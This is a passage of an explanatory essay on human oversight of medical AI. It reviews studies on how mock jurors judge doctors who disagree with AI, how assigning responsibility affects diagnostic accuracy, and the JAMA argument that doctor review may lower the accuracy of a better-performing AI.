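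Researchers who defend human oversight accept much of this. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and extending it beyond the person checking each case. For example, a radiologist might correct individual reports while someone else monitors the AI's results over several weeks and has it retrained if they get worse.

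*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Regulators can use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists, but they need an experiment to find out whether people use it when the AI is wrong.

Green's first step is too strong if it means that reviewers are useless, since the dermatologists who consulted CORA still ended up right on 34% of the questions it got wrong. But even if reviewers catch some errors, his second step still holds whenever an agency assumes they will catch most of them and never measures how many they catch. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure this. Both Green and his critics want evidence that a particular form of oversight works.

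### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November Axios story, reported that doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagreed with an AI. The main evidence is an experiment led by Michael Bernstein and published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who were being sued for missing an abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the other a chest abnormality, which Bettelheim identifies as lung cancer.

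The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed, 73% sided with the patient. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the experiment doesn't show that jurors punish doctors for rightly overruling an AI. A doctor who rightly overrules one will rarely be sued, because the patient usually isn't harmed. But doctors don't know in advance whether they are right. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning risks extra blame if the warning was correct, whereas one who follows a false alarm usually just orders an unnecessary test. Bernstein worries that this will encourage defensive medicine,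 in which doctors order scans mainly to protect themselves.

This pressure discourages radiologists from dismissing an AI's warnings, but not from reporting something the AI missed. In cancer screening, reporting what the AI missed is the more important way to catch its errors.

Information about the AI's error rate can change this. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its all-clears were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Brown University presents this as good news for radiologists because the error rate reminds jurors that AI makes mistakes. But the same information could also legally protect radiologists who agree with a reliable AI without looking carefully.

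Jurors also seem less likely to fault a radiologist who first examined the scan without AI. In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, participants read about a radiologist who concluded that there was no brain bleed, although an AI had correctly flagged one, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist examined the scan only once, after seeing the AI's answer. Others read that the radiologist examined it first without the AI and then again with it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the first group found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53% of the second.

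The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and missed the bleed twice in the second, so participants were rewarding effort rather than the result. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors answer before seeing the AI's answer, if there is time. But the study didn't test cases where a doctor spots the bleed alone and then abandons the right answer after seeing the AI's. In such cases, a record of the first answer could make the doctor look worse.

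### When the AI recommends a treatment

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people about a cancer patient who was harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The participants were members of the American and German public and 248 German doctors, since German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the ratings by the dose the patient received. (One figure, 6.07, corrects an obvious misprint of 60.07.)

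| Dose given | AI's advice | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In all three groups, people judged the same dose less reasonable when the AI had advised against it, although two of the six differences could be due to chance. Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the patient received.

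A doctor deciding whether to follow the AI faces a different comparison, because rejecting its advice also changes the dose. Rejecting the advice lowered the doctor's rating by 0.5 to 0.7 points when the AI recommended the standard dose, but made no significant difference when it recommended a non-standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues' American results closely match those of Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), who had used the same scenario with 2,000 Americans in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

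Doctors can therefore probably reject strange advice without much legal risk. They have less protection when an AI recommends the usual treatment for a patient who needs something else. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law needn't be a barrier to using AI, but the pressure that encourages doctors to use it could also make them worse at checking it.

All these participants judged short written cases, without the lawyers, competing witnesses or jury discussions of a real trial. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents, so nobody knows how much weight courts will give to disagreement with an AI as evidence of negligence.

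### Does making doctors responsible make them better checkers?

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws might make doctors more willing to disagree with an AI, but they might also give them less reason to check it.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 105 doctors to four groups to test how responsibility affects diagnosis. They analysed the results of the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. The doctors diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. For each case, they gave an answer, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if the advice differed from it. Three groups read statements about how doctors and the AI's developers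 shared responsibility. Doctors in the "dynamic" group saw reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Making doctors fully responsible had no clear effect. Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered their accuracy, though the difference was not significant. Equal sharing also clearly made their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. The dynamic group was significantly more accurate than any other group.

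These results are hard to interpret. The groups that shared responsibility equally or dynamically both revised their answers more than the other two, but the equal group was the least accurate and the dynamic group the most. Liu and Wu suggest that equal sharing made doctors feel less accountable, but they didn't measure this. They also don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so the dynamic group may have scored higher because it checked the AI's advice better or because it adopted more good advice. Doctors who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case, so the reminders couldn't help them catch mistakes they shared with it.

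The study gives some reason to doubt that blaming doctors more will make them better at catching an AI's errors. But it had only 24 doctors per group, so full responsibility could have raised or lowered accuracy by about 9 points without the study detecting it.

### The case against having doctors review a better AI

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in JAMA that having doctors review an AI's work may soon make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes their central claim that, when AI consistently outperforms people, "AI alone surpasses human-AI hybrids". They rely partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. They expect AI to be ready to work without supervision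 in some areas of medicine by 2030.

Some of the gaps they cite are large. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of the essay, reports that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning on real patient cases, compared with 76% for doctors using it. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine doctors did so in 16% of a subset of those cases. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors.

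Even at the start of the worked example, review lowers accuracy from the AI's 90% to 84.5%. In every 100 cases, the reviewer corrects 6.4 of the AI's errors but gets about 11.9 cases wrong that the AI got right. If all errors do equal harm, patients would be better off without this reviewer. But the review is worth having if the errors it corrects are, on average, about twice as harmful as those it adds.

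The evidence for the essay's claim has limits, several of which its authors acknowledge. Most of it comes from written or simulated cases, where the AI receives a tidy account of the patient. In one study they cite, the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Their claim that using AI erodes doctors' skills relies on the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result has other possible explanations. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the question, because Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. This is a reason to check which studies they chose, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

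The main medical bodies want doctors to keep making the decisions. The American College of Physicians says AI should "complement and not supplant" doctors' reasoning and decision-making, and the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for the same reason. These are general policies that don't address the essay's evidence, so they don't show that a doctor's review improves accuracy.

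### What is the review for?

The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from a review. Emanuel and his co-authors mainly ask whether it makes care more accurate. The medical bodies also want it to keep a doctor responsible for the decision. Under Article 14, review is mostly meant to prevent harm, which includes detecting the AI's failures. A review can succeed at one of these and fail at another. The reviewer in the worked example catches most of the AI's errors but lowers accuracy. A doctor who signs whatever the AI recommends can be held responsible but catches none of its errors.

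Some of these aims don't require a doctor to have the final say on every case. If an AI is more accurate, a hospital could accept its answers in ordinary cases and check a blinded sample. That would satisfy much of the JAMA argument and still detect failures, but it wouldn't give each patient a doctor who had made the decision and could explain it.

Evidence about accuracy can show how much accuracy patients lose by having a doctor responsible for the final decision, but it can't settle whether they should have one. The argument for having one is also weaker if the doctor has no time to examine the patient's case or expects to be punished for disagreeing with the AI, because the doctor can then take the blame for a decision without having really made it.
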